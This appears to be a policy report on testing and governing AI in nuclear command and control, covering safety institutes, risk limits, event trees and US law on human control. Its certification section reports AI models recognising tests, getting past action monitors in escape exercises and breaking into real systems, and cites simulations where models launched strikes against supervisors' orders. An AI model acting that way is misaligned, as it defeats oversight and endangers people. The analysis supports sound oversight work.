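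The developer decides what happens when a model does badly. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute is not a regulator. Companies can keep a new model from it, or release one that its testers think unsafe. The committee wants the government to close both gaps in the law. A month earlier the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also quotes him promising to legislate wherever necessary, but for now he is only asking companies to comply.

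Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with attracting strong engineers on government pay. They also describe how easily it can lose access. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. If Britain ever used an American model in nuclear planning, its testers could face a similar delay in getting an urgent update.

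The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests, mainly of risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to be the industry's main contact in government and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules, roles that fit awkwardly with having to report problems in those companies' products.

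Outsiders can find it hard to track the centre's agreements with companies. CIO Dive reported that NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and later took the announcement down. The centre needs no agreement to test models that anyone can download, and the models NIST lists as recently tested include several Chinese ones, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before other trusted partners receive them. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, the order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence. A company that declined might attract suspicion, so taking part could become nearly compulsory in practice. Even then, a poor evaluation would not by itself keep a model off the market.

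A pre-release test covers only the model as the company sells it, but a military contractor may later give it new instructions, connect it to classified databases and show its answers to officers. Under its mandate, the American centre covers commercial systems and only coordinates with the Defense Department. The British institute cannot require private companies or the Ministry of Defence to hand over a model.

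### The links with defence and nuclear agencies

The widest formal link between an AI safety institute and the military is the American taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024. The civilian institute chaired the taskforce, and the first members included the Pentagon's AI office, the National Security Agency, and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories. They agreed to develop tests together and to run joint exercises in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The tests and exercises cover subjects that include nuclear security and conventional military capabilities.

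TRAINS continued after the change of administration, and in May 2026 NIST reported that it had participants from more than ten agencies. Civilian testers can use it to meet people who understand nuclear weapons, but it does not entitle them to enter a command centre. Its stated purpose is to manage the risks of new commercial technology, not to approve the military's own systems.

Classified testing has moved away from the civilian centre. The June order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", created classified benchmarks that the NSA administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Results on these benchmarks determine which models are powerful enough for the voluntary review, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The order gave the work to the Treasury, the NSA's director and the cybersecurity agency CISA,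 and required them only to consult NIST's director. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the assessments may build on tests the civilian centre has already done.

The closest cooperation on a nuclear subject has been between a company, Anthropic, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American warheads. By August 2025 they had been working together for over a year on how to use Anthropic's Claude models safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). They then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. It is meant to flag requests for weapon designs but not a student's question about how a reactor works.

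FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how Anthropic and the NNSA developed and tested the classifier. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs. Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts to avoid using customers' private conversations, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly. The classifier was right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests. Anthropic's *Nuclear Safeguards for AI* reports that the company was already running the classifier on real conversations and planned to share the approach with other developers.

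### A safe chatbot is not a fit adviser

All this work addresses whether a model could help someone build or obtain a weapon. A model can be safe in that respect and still be unfit for nuclear command. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about missiles would be very safe for public use but useless in a warning centre. Conversely, a model that explains missile trajectories perfectly might be useful to a warning officer but dangerous if a terrorist had access to it.

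Acceptable error rates also differ. If Anthropic's classifier flags an innocent physics student, a person can review the conversation later, with little harm done. Software that sorted ten thousand tracked objects a day with the same 96 per cent accuracy would make 400 mistakes daily, and an officer might have only minutes to deal with each.

Some researchers have come closer to testing fitness. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues told five language models to act as leaders of rival countries in a simulation. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that models with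 better reasoning were not safer.

Those models are well out of date, and current ones may behave better or worse. The experiments also had the model make the leader's decisions, which no government proposes. A language model in nuclear command is more likely to summarise reports from people and other machines. Testers would need to know how often it omits an important doubt from a summary, whether rewording the same report changes its conclusion, and how it responds when it loses a data feed. They would have to test it with officers present, since officers may make better decisions with a slightly less accurate model that shows its sources than with a more accurate one that doesn't.

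The scope of such a test would be hard to define. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's plan to link the command networks of all its forces includes nuclear command and relies on AI to interpret incoming information.

### Where to put a military institute

A government that wanted this kind of testing could add a classified branch to its civilian institute, create a new body inside the defence ministry, or give the job to a nuclear weapons laboratory.

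| Design | Expertise | Independence | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified branch of a civilian institute | Strong on AI models, weak on nuclear operations | Outside the military, but reliant on AI companies' goodwill | Many staff would need nuclear clearance for the first time |
| Body inside the defence ministry | Close to the operators, but short of people who can test models | Weakest, because it answers to the ministry that buys the system | Easiest to arrange |
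| Nuclear weapons laboratory | Strong on weapons and simulation, less so on warning and command | Separate from the forces, but part of the weapons programme | Good for weapon secrets; command secrets may need separate approval |

The civilian institutes are ahead in testing methods. The British institute's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that other national institutes already use it. A classified branch could presumably run it on a closed network. The main difficulty is getting access to military systems. American policy assigns the civilian centre unclassified work, and the June order put the NSA in charge of the secret benchmarks. A classified branch would need a law or a presidential order requiring the military to hand over its systems, because a military command has even more reason than a company to keep a bad result secret.

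A body inside the defence ministry would have easier access to the system, the operators and the incident logs. It could also stop a purchase if ministers made its approval a condition of the contract. The American centre already has a civilian version of this role. An agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, lets it support AI evaluation during federal procurement. But testers inside the ministry would face the same pressure as American surety inspectors who grade units in their own command, so they would need to report to someone above the officials who wanted the system.

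A weapons laboratory already has cleared scientists, large computers and long practice in judging devices that nobody is allowed to test in full. It may also be more independent than it first appears, because it does not work for the commanders who would use a warning tool. But its own programme would compromise it in other ways, since a laboratory that depends on a model for its research has a reason to judge that model favourably. The American laboratories have tried out commercial models.

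Experience with nuclear inspections may also be hard to apply to AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, explain that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. For example, under a 1987 treaty, inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to trace how neural networks reach their answers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

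The classified branch seems the best of the three options, if the law gives it a right of access. A government can more easily clear an AI expert for nuclear secrets, or bring in a retired missile-warning officer, than make a ministry employee indifferent to the ministry's wishes. The laboratory could supply the simulations, and the ministry could supply the operators. In a smaller nuclear-armed state, where perhaps a few dozen people can test advanced models, the choice among the three may matter less than whether those people can report a failure without losing their careers.

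### What a test result can certify

The Air Force's rules for certifying weapon software are based on the assumption that a program will run in service as it did in testing. This is reasonable for ordinary code, but the evidence from 2026 makes it doubtful for advanced language models.

One problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs than before that the model could distinguish evaluations from real use, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). Such a model may behave better in tests, even without any plan to deceive, because training can reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests without having the same effect elsewhere. The American centre has also published research on models that cheat in evaluations, which would make them look more capable than they are.

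A second problem is supervising a model after it has been tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use another program to check that text for signs of trouble. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how such methods might weaken. The UK institute then tracked the relevant properties in the models it tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of these properties were getting worse, some faster than the institute had expected.

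The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reports that models solve more hard problems without writing their reasoning down and, when asked, can better control what their written reasoning shows. When told to escape from a weak simulated enclosure, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

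Suppose a nuclear certificate rested on 3,000 test cases in which a model made no dangerous error. A model with a true error rate of one in a thousand would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, so the testers could be fairly confident that the rate was lower. But the calculation works only if the cases are a fair sample of real use and the model behaves the same way in testing as in real use. If the model behaves differently in response to signs that it is being tested, running more cases would not fix the problem.

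Testers can check whether a system responds differently to a recognizable exercise by running the same scenario twice, once with the usual exercise labels and once with every such clue removed. Different answers would be a good reason to refuse the certificate, but matching answers would be weaker evidence for granting it, because the testers might have missed a clue.

Nuclear command makes the difficulty worse because almost every attack a model sees will be an exercise, so it could learn to treat a real attack as another drill. Something similar has happened in cybersecurity. The Commons committee mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its models, told that they were in a simulation, broke into real outside systems. The models gave too little weight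 to signs that their surroundings were real. NORAD had the opposite problem in November 1979, when simulated data looked like a real attack.

These worries apply mainly to general-purpose language models. A small network that only sorts radar tracks probably cannot represent that it is being tested, though it can still fail on kinds of tracks that were not in its training data. A certificate should therefore specify which type of model it covers. For a language model, it should list the exact version, instructions and data connections, expire within months, and lapse immediately if the model's monitors stop working.

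### When the supplier objects

In early 2026, the Pentagon was using Anthropic's models on classified networks and wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human involvement. When the talks failed in late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and the early court rulings differed.

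Neither exception mentioned nuclear command, but the argument applies to it. Anthropic said that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. It also said that, as far as it knew, its limits had never affected a government mission. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces operate, and a contractor should not have a veto.

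A Pentagon official told the press that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop an incoming nuclear missile, and answered that the military could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence.

The Pentagon is right that nobody should have to call a supplier while a missile is in flight, but Anthropic's exceptions were conditions to settle beforehand and would not require such a call. An aircraft maker similarly states in advance the speed at which the wings may fail, so the pilot does not have to ask during a flight. This comparison fits autonomous weapons, where Anthropic made a claim about reliability that engineers could test, better than surveillance, where its objection was largely about rights, which voters have a stronger claim to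 settle than a company does.

A supplier has some advantages over a government institute as a check. It knows more than any outsider about how its model fails, and it can refuse to sell, whereas neither civilian institute can block anything. The public also learned something about military AI contracts from the dispute that it would probably not have learned from an inspector's classified report.

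But a supplier cannot easily see what happens on a classified network, and it has money at stake whichever way it decides. The customer can also go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did when it reached an agreement with OpenAI at about the same time. Other companies saw what happened to Anthropic after it refused, so some may keep quiet about a weakness. Despite the break, Anthropic joined OpenAI and four other companies in September in signing a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

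A government could keep the useful part of this check without giving companies control over operations. It could require any supplier of AI for nuclear-related work to report known faults and unsafe uses to a cleared tester, and forbid the defence ministry from cancelling the supplier's other contracts in retaliation for an honest report. The tester could then try to reproduce the fault on the military version of the model, which the supplier may never have seen.

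## Proposals for numerical limits on the risk from AI

A government could have a capable inspectorate, ethics committee and testing institute without having decided how reliable an AI system must be before it may influence a nuclear decision. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes that each nuclear-armed state estimate the probability of its command system causing an accidental launch, and keep it below an agreed limit, such as one in ten million a year.

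Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, both of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, published the proposal three weeks after the American and Chinese leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They thought such promises created a false sense of security because people cannot tell from them how often a machine's mistake might still lead to a launch.

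### A limit borrowed from reactor safety

The method comes from the regulation of civil reactors. American regulators at first mostly told operators what equipment to install, such as several backup safety systems, without working out how likely any particular accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used probabilistic risk assessment, which traces the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates the chance of each. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded its research into the technique. The industry also pressed for rules that required a result and let the operator choose the method. In the commission's example, a rule for skydivers could require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device.

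Saltini and Pan give three reasons to regulate nuclear command in the same way. States will use AI differently, so a rule written for one kind of system will not suit all of them. The technology also changes faster than any list of required safeguards. Finally, engineers cannot trace a fault through a trained model as they can through a circuit, so it is more practical to estimate how often the model fails. Under their proposal, states would first agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use, then set measurable limits based on that goal. If a system exceeded a limit, the state would have to remove its riskiest AI components or improve the safeguards around them.

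They give no derivation for one in ten million. It is ten times stricter than the 1986 reactor benchmark they cite, which was less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. That benchmark's history is less encouraging than their account suggests. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission memorandum records that the one-in-a-million figure was only "proposed for further staff examination" in the 1986 policy. In a later study, the staff concluded that they could not develop it into a guideline without making it stricter than the safety goals behind it (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1998). The commission also has a goal of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy paper explains that safety goals are for general use and should not decide individual licences. The reactor precedent therefore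 supports using a number as a benchmark more than as a pass mark for a particular machine.

The limit would apply to each state. If all nine nuclear-armed states only just met it, the chance of an accidental launch somewhere would be a little under one in a million a year, or about one in 11,000 over a century.

### What a false-alarm rate of one in a million means

Even a tiny error rate can produce mostly false alarms. A hypothetical warning classifier that judges once a minute whether sensor data show a missile attack would make 525,600 judgements a year. If it raised a false alarm once in a million judgements, it would average 0.53 false alarms a year, or about one every two years.

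Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, and the classifier would almost certainly detect it. Real alarms would average 0.001 a year and false ones 0.53, so only about 0.2 per cent of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the classifier could raise no more than one false alarm in about 526 million judgements.

The base rate is the underlying frequency of an event, here one attack in a thousand years, and people often ignore it. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) illustrates the mistake with an imaginary search for alien signals, in which ten signals out of a million are artificial and the software classifies 99.9 per cent of signals correctly. The software would flag about 1,000 natural signals along with the ten artificial ones, so a flagged signal would have about a 1 per cent chance of being artificial, but an astronomer who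 ignored the base rate might put the chance at 99.9 per cent.

On 5 October 1960, American early-warning radar reported missiles coming from Siberia. According to *Man and Machine* (2013), the alarm was at level 5, which meant the same 99.9 per cent likelihood of attack, although the Soviet leader was in New York, which made an attack very unlikely. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts that in 1983 the Soviet system reported an attack with the "highest" confidence, while Stanislav Petrov put the odds at 50/50. For the invented classifier, even 50/50 would be far too high an estimate of the chance that an alarm was real.

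A 0.2 per cent chance of nuclear attack is still a good reason to wake people up and check the other sensors, but not to launch. The same alarm would be more likely to be real during a crisis. If tension raised the chance of attack to one in ten a year, about 16 per cent of alarms would be real, even though the classifier had not changed. If the screen shows only a confidence percentage, operators can't tell what base rate the designers assumed.

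A limit on false alarms would also need a matching limit on missed attacks, because a state could otherwise meet the false-alarm limit by switching its warning system off. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) examines a similar trade-off in systems that flag suspicious people. Requiring more matching signals before flagging someone quickly reduces false flags but also makes the system miss more real targets. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats warning as a decision that balances the costs of both errors, with the analyst revising the estimated danger as each new signal arrives. In nuclear command, that balance would depend heavily on whether a state's forces could survive a first strike, because a government with submarines hidden at sea can wait for more evidence.

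### From a false alarm to a launch

Saltini and Pan's limit concerns launches, and most false alarms would never lead to one. To connect false alarms to launches, they suggest an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each point where someone or something could stop it. In their example, an AI system invents threat data. Backup systems might correct the data, or operators might check it against the original sensor readings. If both fail, the false data goes up the chain of command and officials prepare strike options in response.

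They put no figures on the branches. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Probability | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system reports an attack that is not happening | Once every two years | Logs of false alarms |
| Backup systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 | Results from running the same data through the backup |
| Operators fail to notice when they check the source data | 1 in 100 | Exercises with planted errors |
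| Leaders order a launch because of the false warning | 1 in 1,000 | Wargames, which are weak evidence |

Multiplying the four gives one accidental launch in 20 million years, which is within the limit. But assessors have to estimate each probability for the case where the earlier safeguards have already failed. Operators may become less careful when the backup seems to confirm the alarm, a form of automation bias. If they then accepted one false alarm in five, the rate would rise to one accidental launch in a million years, ten times the limit. A full assessment would also add the rates for every other fault that could start such a chain.

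### How much testing a small number needs

If a program has a probability *p* of failing in one trial, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* need enough trials that a program failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, so they need about 3/*p* trials.

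To show that a classifier raises a false alarm less than once in a million judgements, testers would need about 3 million judgements without a false alarm. To show a rate below one in ten million, they would need about 30 million, which would take 57 years at one judgement a minute. A single false alarm during the test would raise that total to about 47 million.

Computers can run the trials much faster than that, but the trials also have to be independent. Two consecutive minutes of empty sky provide hardly more information than one, and 30 million scenarios from the same simulator all share its errors. Retraining the model would also reset the count to zero, for the same reason that Air Force checkers would have to repeat their tests.

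The launch limit is far harder to test because it applies to a year rather than a single judgement. By the same rule, direct proof would take 30 million years of operation without an accidental launch. The world has had nuclear weapons for 81 years, and even if all those years had been equally dangerous, the absence of an accidental launch would only rule out a risk above about 4 per cent a year. Officials would therefore have to calculate the risk from parts that they can test, which is why Saltini and Pan need the event tree.

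### What reactor regulators think of AI

The calculation needs a failure rate for the AI component, and the civil regulators whose methods Saltini and Pan want to borrow doubt that anyone can estimate one. Three months before the proposal, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a larger system. They also thought that most AI systems were too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. Their paper covers civil facilities, and they say it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance.

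One proposal is to make the surrounding system safe enough to tolerate the AI's failures. Designers could use conventional software to restrict the AI's outputs, choose the simplest technology that works, and add independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on a single layer. In a 2025 brief, Saltini similarly argued that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. The brief proposes setting thresholds according to the technology, its role, and the human control and backup around it, but it gives no figure.

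An auditor could apply this approach to the invented event tree by disregarding the claimed false-alarm rate and assuming one convincing false alarm a month. The other safeguards would let one in ten million of these alarms lead to a launch, so the yearly risk would be about 1.2 in a million, twelve times the limit. The state would have to strengthen the safeguards or remove the AI, and nobody would have to prove exactly how reliable the model was.

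The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does on its own. In the most demanding category, people may be able to check the AI's output in principle but lack the time. Missile warning could easily belong in that category, even when a person must approve every launch.

They also give an example of a risk that designers could overlook. An AI tool might recommend less maintenance for a power station's turbine. The turbine could then trip more often, shutting down the reactor and straining its safety systems. An AI tool that scheduled repairs to missile-warning radars could seem just as harmless but leave officers with only one working channel during an alarm.

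*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) attempts to close the gap in method. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own work is mostly on other problems. Its *How the NRC is Preparing for SI Technologies in the Nuclear Industry*, last updated in November 2026, lists research on planning inspections and analysing documents, which would not supply the missing failure rates. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", meaning AI.) However, a review of more than 500 of the commission's regulatory guides found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that might need clarification.

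### Why a second sensor helps less than it seems to

Separate layers lower the risk only to the extent that their faults are unrelated. In the earlier invented example, a satellite channel and a radar channel that each gave a false reading once in a thousand checks would both be wrong only once in a million checks, provided their faults were unrelated.

Now suppose that once in ten thousand checks a single fault affects both channels, such as a corrupted clock signal, a bad software update or a gap in their models' shared training data. The chance of a joint false reading rises from 1 in a million to about 101 in a million (1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000). The shared fault causes 99 per cent of these errors, and this can happen even if nobody has merged the two channels into one AI model.

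Better sensors would hardly help. If engineers made the separate faults in each channel ten times rarer, the total would fall only from 101 in a million to about 100. A third sensor with the same weakness would not help much either. The engineers would need to make the channels less alike, perhaps by using different suppliers and training data, or by running one channel on ordinary code.

A contractor might test each channel separately and multiply the error rates, so an auditor should ask for a joint test. Testers would run recordings of the same events through both channels and count how often both went wrong. By the 3/*p* rule, supporting a claim of one joint error in a million events would take about 3 million independent events with no joint error.

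### The Federation of American Scientists' framework

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has proposed a way to assess these risks without setting a limit. Its work began with a workshop of 30 specialists in February 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that the specialists knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to use AI in NC3, or for comparing AI with other solutions. For example, a change in doctrine or a simpler upgrade might give a president more time to decide, with less risk than AI.

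The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* sets out what an official assessment should test. One part would measure how often a model invents information, using data similar to what it would process in service. Another would test whether operators accept the system's mistakes when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. In a third, testers would attack the system to see how the model and its operators react.

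US Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the military research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. Strategic Command knows the operations best, but it would help write the standard for systems it wants to use and then help judge them. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, whose current members lack expertise in AI.

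After a second meeting in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) added model drift to the list of things to test. Drift occurs when conditions change and a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. The think tank expects nuclear uses to need a much higher standard of reliability than ordinary software. It also wants tools to be reviewed and tested again whenever they move from a supporting job to a more sensitive one.

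The Federation's tests could supply some of the probabilities in Saltini and Pan's event tree, such as how often a tired operator accepts a false report. But if nobody has set a limit in advance, officials who want the system can decide that a poor result is good enough.

### Can anyone trust the answer?

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that no current model or simulation can fully represent nuclear command during a real crisis. It argues for the precautionary principle, under which a government should hold back when it cannot rule out a disaster. Someone who takes this view may see little use in an event tree, because the worst failures could follow a sequence of events that nobody anticipated.

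Data is scarcest for missed attacks. Warning systems record plenty of harmless events, which help to measure false alarms, but estimates of missed attacks have to come from simulations and test launches.

Adversaries are another difficulty for numerical limits. A reactor's pumps mostly fail by chance, but an enemy who wants to fool a warning system will look for the one input in a million that it misclassifies, and can then use it repeatedly. The average failure rate from testing would therefore be a poor guide to how often the system would fail under attack. The enemy could also introduce a new missile or decoy that makes earlier tests obsolete.

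Numerical limits also risk false precision. The result of the invented event tree depends heavily on the one-in-a-thousand chance that leaders launch because of a false warning, which nobody can measure. If the true chance were one in a hundred, the risk would be ten times higher. Saltini and Pan accept that risk assessment deals badly with human behaviour and organisational culture, so they would keep several layers of backup whatever the calculation showed. They also admit that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are not enough.

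A more practical argument for a numerical limit is that it makes officials write down their assumptions, which an auditor can then challenge. Verbal descriptions of risk can hide a disagreement, as the Federation's own publications show. Its 2025 workshop report lists early warning among the low-stakes uses, at least for older forms of AI, while its memo places it among those with much higher stakes. If both had to include probabilities, a reader could see whether the difference lay in their assumptions about the software, the backups or the meaning of "low".

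Other safety rules for AI are also vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most thresholds for dangerous AI are qualitative. For example, a developer might promise to act if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, but that phrase is too vague to enforce consistently. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers five principles for AI in the nuclear enterprise, including meaningful human control over nuclear decisions. A government can easily adopt principles like these, but an auditor would struggle to show that it had broken one.

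Officials can also loosen a numerical limit when it becomes inconvenient. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes efforts to lower established nuclear safety thresholds in order to build civil and defence facilities faster. Saltini and Pan expect that a state which feels weaker than its rivals may accept more risk from AI in return for faster decisions. A published limit would at least make any loosening visible. Where reliable estimates are missing, officials could set the limit conservatively to leave a margin for error, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends.

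Comparing a new system with the old one takes much less data than testing it against an absolute limit. Before replacing an old warning program with a trained model, testers could run both on the same years of recorded sensor data and count the false alarms from each. This would partly test Saltini and Pan's broader goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and testers would not need to know whether the total risk was one in ten million or one in ten thousand. For missed attacks and the behaviour of leaders, the assessment should give a wide range instead of a single figure. If the system met the limit at one end of the range but not at the other, the official who approved it should have to explain in writing which end they believed and why.

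## US laws and directives on human control

US rules try to keep a person in control of nuclear use. No US law sets the numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch that Saltini and Pan propose. The commitment to human control first appeared as one sentence of policy in 2022 and has since been written into a presidential framework, a statute and a draft ban. Its legal form is now stronger, but the statute and the draft ban cover less of the decision to use nuclear weapons than the original sentence did.

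A rule's force depends on how Congress or the president writes it. A statement of policy announces what the country intends, with no penalty for departing from it. A prohibition makes an act unlawful. A spending limit bars officials from using public money for a particular purpose, so anyone who does so also breaks the laws on spending. A duty to certify requires a named official to sign a statement that a condition holds, so Congress knows who is responsible if it does not.

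### The sentence of 2022 and the framework of 2024

The Biden administration set out its nuclear policy publicly in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop whenever an action is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons.

Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the White House, described the commitment's origin in *Nukes and AI*, an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk. A national commission on AI had recommended restrictions in 2021, and McGuire suggested that the government adopt one. Defense officials found the idea odd, and it got into the review almost because they had more important things to argue about. McGuire complains that people now misquote the commitment as "no AI in NC3". He thinks AI belongs throughout the network, especially in early warning,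 and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president.

The text covers more than the president's decision, because it includes actions that inform the president. An officer who checks a satellite warning before passing it up the chain is taking such an action. If software took over that check, the United States would arguably breach its commitment, even if the president still gave the order. But a commander could reply that the check was useful without being "critical".

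The sentence has no legal force, and a president can drop it. The Trump administration decided against a full posture review, and the Pentagon has been reviewing nuclear strategy internally, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*. No new review has therefore replaced the sentence, but the administration that set this policy left office in January 2025.

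In October 2024 the Biden White House issued its Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. It prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Agencies' own AI officials were to apply the rules. A president can replace such a framework without asking Congress, and in June 2026 President Trump issued his own memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11. It is now uncertain whether the 2024 ban remains in force.

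### The 2023 bill

In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred federal spending on the use of an autonomous weapon system, without meaningful human control, to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch.

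The bill defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets, and over the time, place and manner of the system's use. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) describes the bill as requiring human oversight of every process that informs or executes a launch, but the bill's definitions are narrower and apply to a weapon that acts by itself.

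Most of the AI that officials and contractors discuss for nuclear command would therefore have stayed unregulated. The bill would not have covered a model that sorted missile tracks, summarised intelligence or ranked strike options for an officer to approve. If such a model wrongly reported an attack and the president ordered a launch in response, people would still have controlled every step the bill mentioned.

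Neither chamber voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Kasperowicz reports in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill* that Lieu also offered an amendment on human control to the yearly defence policy bill, with support from both parties. Senior officers said they already left such decisions to people, so the ban would probably have changed little at the time, but it would also have placed little burden on the military.

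### What Congress enacted for 2025

Congress took a milder approach in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which became law in December 2024. The section's text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, has two parts. In the first, a "sense of Congress" (a formal expression of opinion), Congress welcomes AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and planning, and urges care that AI does not make the country's most important weapons easier to compromise.

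The second part states a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists are the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is a deliberate step, such as turning a key.

Section 1638 omits the word "informing", which appeared in the 2022 sentence. That sentence covered both the information that reaches the president and the carrying out of an order, whereas the human action in section 1638 comes after the president has decided. A warning model could therefore shape everything a president believed about an attack without violating section 1638, provided that people carried out the order.

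Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA was Congress's first legislation on AI and nuclear weapons, but it does not ensure that final authorisation stays under human control. It contains no ban, spending limit, reporting requirement or penalty, and nobody has to certify that the safeguards are intact. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, presents it as ensuring human control in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

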